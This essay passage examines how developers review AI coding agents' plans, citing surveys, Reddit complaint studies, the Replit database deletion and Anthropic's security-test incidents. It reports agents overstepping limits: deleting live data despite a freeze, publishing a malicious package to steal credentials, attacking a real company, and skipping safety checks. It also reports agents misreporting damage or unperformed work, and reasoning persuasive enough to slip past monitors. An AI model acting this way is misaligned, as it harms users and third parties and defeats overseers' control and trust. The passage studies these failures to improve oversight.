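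The survey responses are consistent with this. In open-ended answers, 28 developers described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan and two as unsuitable. For high-level plans, such as a system's architecture, 13 described agents as suitable and 23 as unsuitable. Current models are probably better at planning than those of 2025. Huang and colleagues recruited respondents from people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and only 249 of the 4,141 they contacted responded, so the survey probably missed developers who had given up on agents.

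Two of the observed developers had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither gave the agent more than six steps at a time. At that rate, a 70-step plan takes at least 12 handovers, and the developer can check the work after each one. In the benchmarks, agents rarely followed long plans from start to finish, which suggests that splitting them up is sensible. But the study didn't measure whether developers who did so got better results.

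The developers planned mostly to save effort and money and to improve quality. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They worked on plans with the agent so that they would have less to review and repair later. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects similar accounts. One developer reviews the plan "before it goes off and does a ton of work" and runs up the bill. Another asks a second model to criticize difficult plans and finds that this often improves them greatly. A third says that code is much easier to review when it follows the developer's own specification. These are good reasons to plan even when the agent can't do serious damage.

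Planning can also make people check less. Five of the 17 interviewees relied on the plan when they reviewed finished work, assuming the agent had followed it. One who looks at the plan and the final result said, "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky because in most of the benchmark runs by Oota and colleagues, the agent departed from the plan it had just written. A reviewer who doesn't read the log could miss a skipped step, such as a backup. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, and most delegated small tasks, so the interviews show that the habit exists but not how common it is or how much harm it does.

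Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers and analysed discussions on Reddit. They found that people manage the burden of supervision by putting more effort into planning, handing some of the checking to other agents, and saving repeated guidance for reuse. The 19 developers also drew diagrams of how they supervise agents, and the researchers used these to build a model that begins with planning. But the researchers had just shown the developers an older framework that also begins with planning, which may have influenced the drawings.

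Written plans don't necessarily record the choices that most need review. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* found that plans in open-source projects mostly contain implementation steps, the files involved, and tests. It found none that worked through unclear requirements or explored alternative designs. Such a plan for the customer database would include the deletion query and a test for it, but wouldn't discuss whether a missing login is a good sign of inactivity. Developers may settle such questions in earlier conversations, which the plan files don't record. The files also don't show whether anyone approved the plan.

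### Failures that users report

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers used software to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 complaints about how an agent had handled delegated work. Of these, 13.0% were about ignored instructions and another 11.5% were about the agent leaving the expected course. The researchers paraphrased one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Only 1.8% of the complaints were about the plan itself, for example that it was needlessly complicated.

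Bad plans may be more common than complaints suggest. A user who spots a bad plan during review can fix it before it does harm, and then has little to complain about. A user who misses the flaw may blame the result on something else. The researchers also excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task, and some of those probably began with a bad plan.

The researchers then showed 73 experienced users examples of failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The frequency of each kind of failure in this group was unrelated to its frequency on Reddit, so the 11.5% shouldn't be read as a rate in ordinary use. Between 14 and 17 people judged each kind, too few for precise estimates. The kinds they rated as more severe tended to be those they considered harder to notice, such as acting without permission or reporting work that the agent hadn't done. If that is right, users'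 reports will understate how common the most severe failures are.

Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common lasting remedy was to change the agent's instructions, which helps only if the agent follows them.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to SFist (2025), the instructions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

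Lemkin had asked to approve changes in advance, but the software gave him goal delegation instead. The freeze and the directive were only text for the model to follow, and nothing stopped it from running commands on the live data. A list of proposed changes would probably have shown the harmful step, because a command that deletes a database is easy to recognise, but the agent never presented one.

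The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible story about its actions without any record of what caused them. Its account of the damage was certainly unreliable, since it told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored and he then restored it. The Stack dismissed the affair as a social media storm and suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual. That is a fair point about the recovery, but it doesn't excuse the freeze's failure to prevent changes.

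Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically". Masad also announced that Replit had improved its backups and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

Separating the databases is the strongest of these protections, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it, whatever its plan or instructions. The planning mode protects the data only until the user lets the agent start work. After that, something else has to keep the agent from departing from the plan.

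Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts, the agent's messages and Masad's replies. Without the full command log, outsiders cannot check what the agent had read just before the deletion. One incident also cannot show how often such incidents happen.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions prescribed no method and set no limits on where to look. This was almost pure goal delegation, and the only intended limit was a lack of internet access. The operators believed this limit was in place and told the model so, but a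 configuration error had left the connection open.

The most serious case was a run of 1,881 actions by the model Claude Mythos 5. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic traces the harmful decision to actions 60 to 69. The model had read in a test document that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain software package, and that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

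A plan written before the run could not have shown this step, because the idea came from a document the model hadn't read yet. A rule requiring new approval for any material change would have stopped the run at about action 69, but a reviewer might well have approved the step. Anthropic and the partner that built the test both thought it was isolated from the internet, so publishing a package would have looked like a harmless move in a simulation. Testing the network connection would have been more useful than reading the plan carefully.

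In another case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. A plan to "find a weakness in the company's website" would have read the same for either target. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would have needed the exact address and a reason to check who owned it.

In its first account, in July, Anthropic suggested that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. The September tests make this less certain. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that the model should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A plan approved at the start of a long run comes much earlier than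 that. The comparison isn't exact, because the model in these replays was already pursuing a harmful course, and limits set at the outset might have kept it from starting.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Either the written limit had some effect on the newer models or they were less inclined to cause harm anyway, but the limit did not reliably restrain any of the three.

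According to Anthropic, the classifiers behind auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written so persuasively that everything was a simulation. A well-argued plan could mislead a person in the same way. Anthropic itself accepted the model's explanation in July, then concluded in September that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

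These incidents don't show how often similar ones happen in ordinary work, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the public versions' safeguards. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Anthropic is judging its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### Smaller incidents inside Anthropic

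Anthropic has also published less dramatic cases from its own staff's use of Claude Code. These cases are closer to what most companies will encounter, and they suggest which kinds of harm a plan can reveal.

| What the user wanted | What the agent tried to do | Would a plan have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code) | Delete branches from the shared server | Yes, if it said where the branches were |
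| Cancel a job on a shared computer cluster | Cancel the job with the most similar name | Only if it identified the job |
| Get read-only access to billing data | Request full administrative control | Yes, if it named the level of access |
| Save a report to an internal drive | Publish it on a public site after the upload failed | No, unless it covered a failed upload |
| Release new software | Skip a safety check after the check failed | No, unless it covered a failed check |

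In the first three cases, the agent filled a gap in the request or chose more access than it needed, and a detailed enough plan would have shown that choice. In the last two, the agent took the harmful step in response to an obstacle that came up during the work. Similarly, in the security tests, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company after it had trouble reaching the fictional one. A reviewer can ask in advance what the agent will do if a step fails, but no plan will cover every failure.

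Anthropic chose these examples to explain why it built auto mode, and it doesn't say how many other incidents there were or how many were of each kind. A company that logs both its approved plans and its agents' actions could count the incidents of each kind, which would show how much harm better plan review could prevent.
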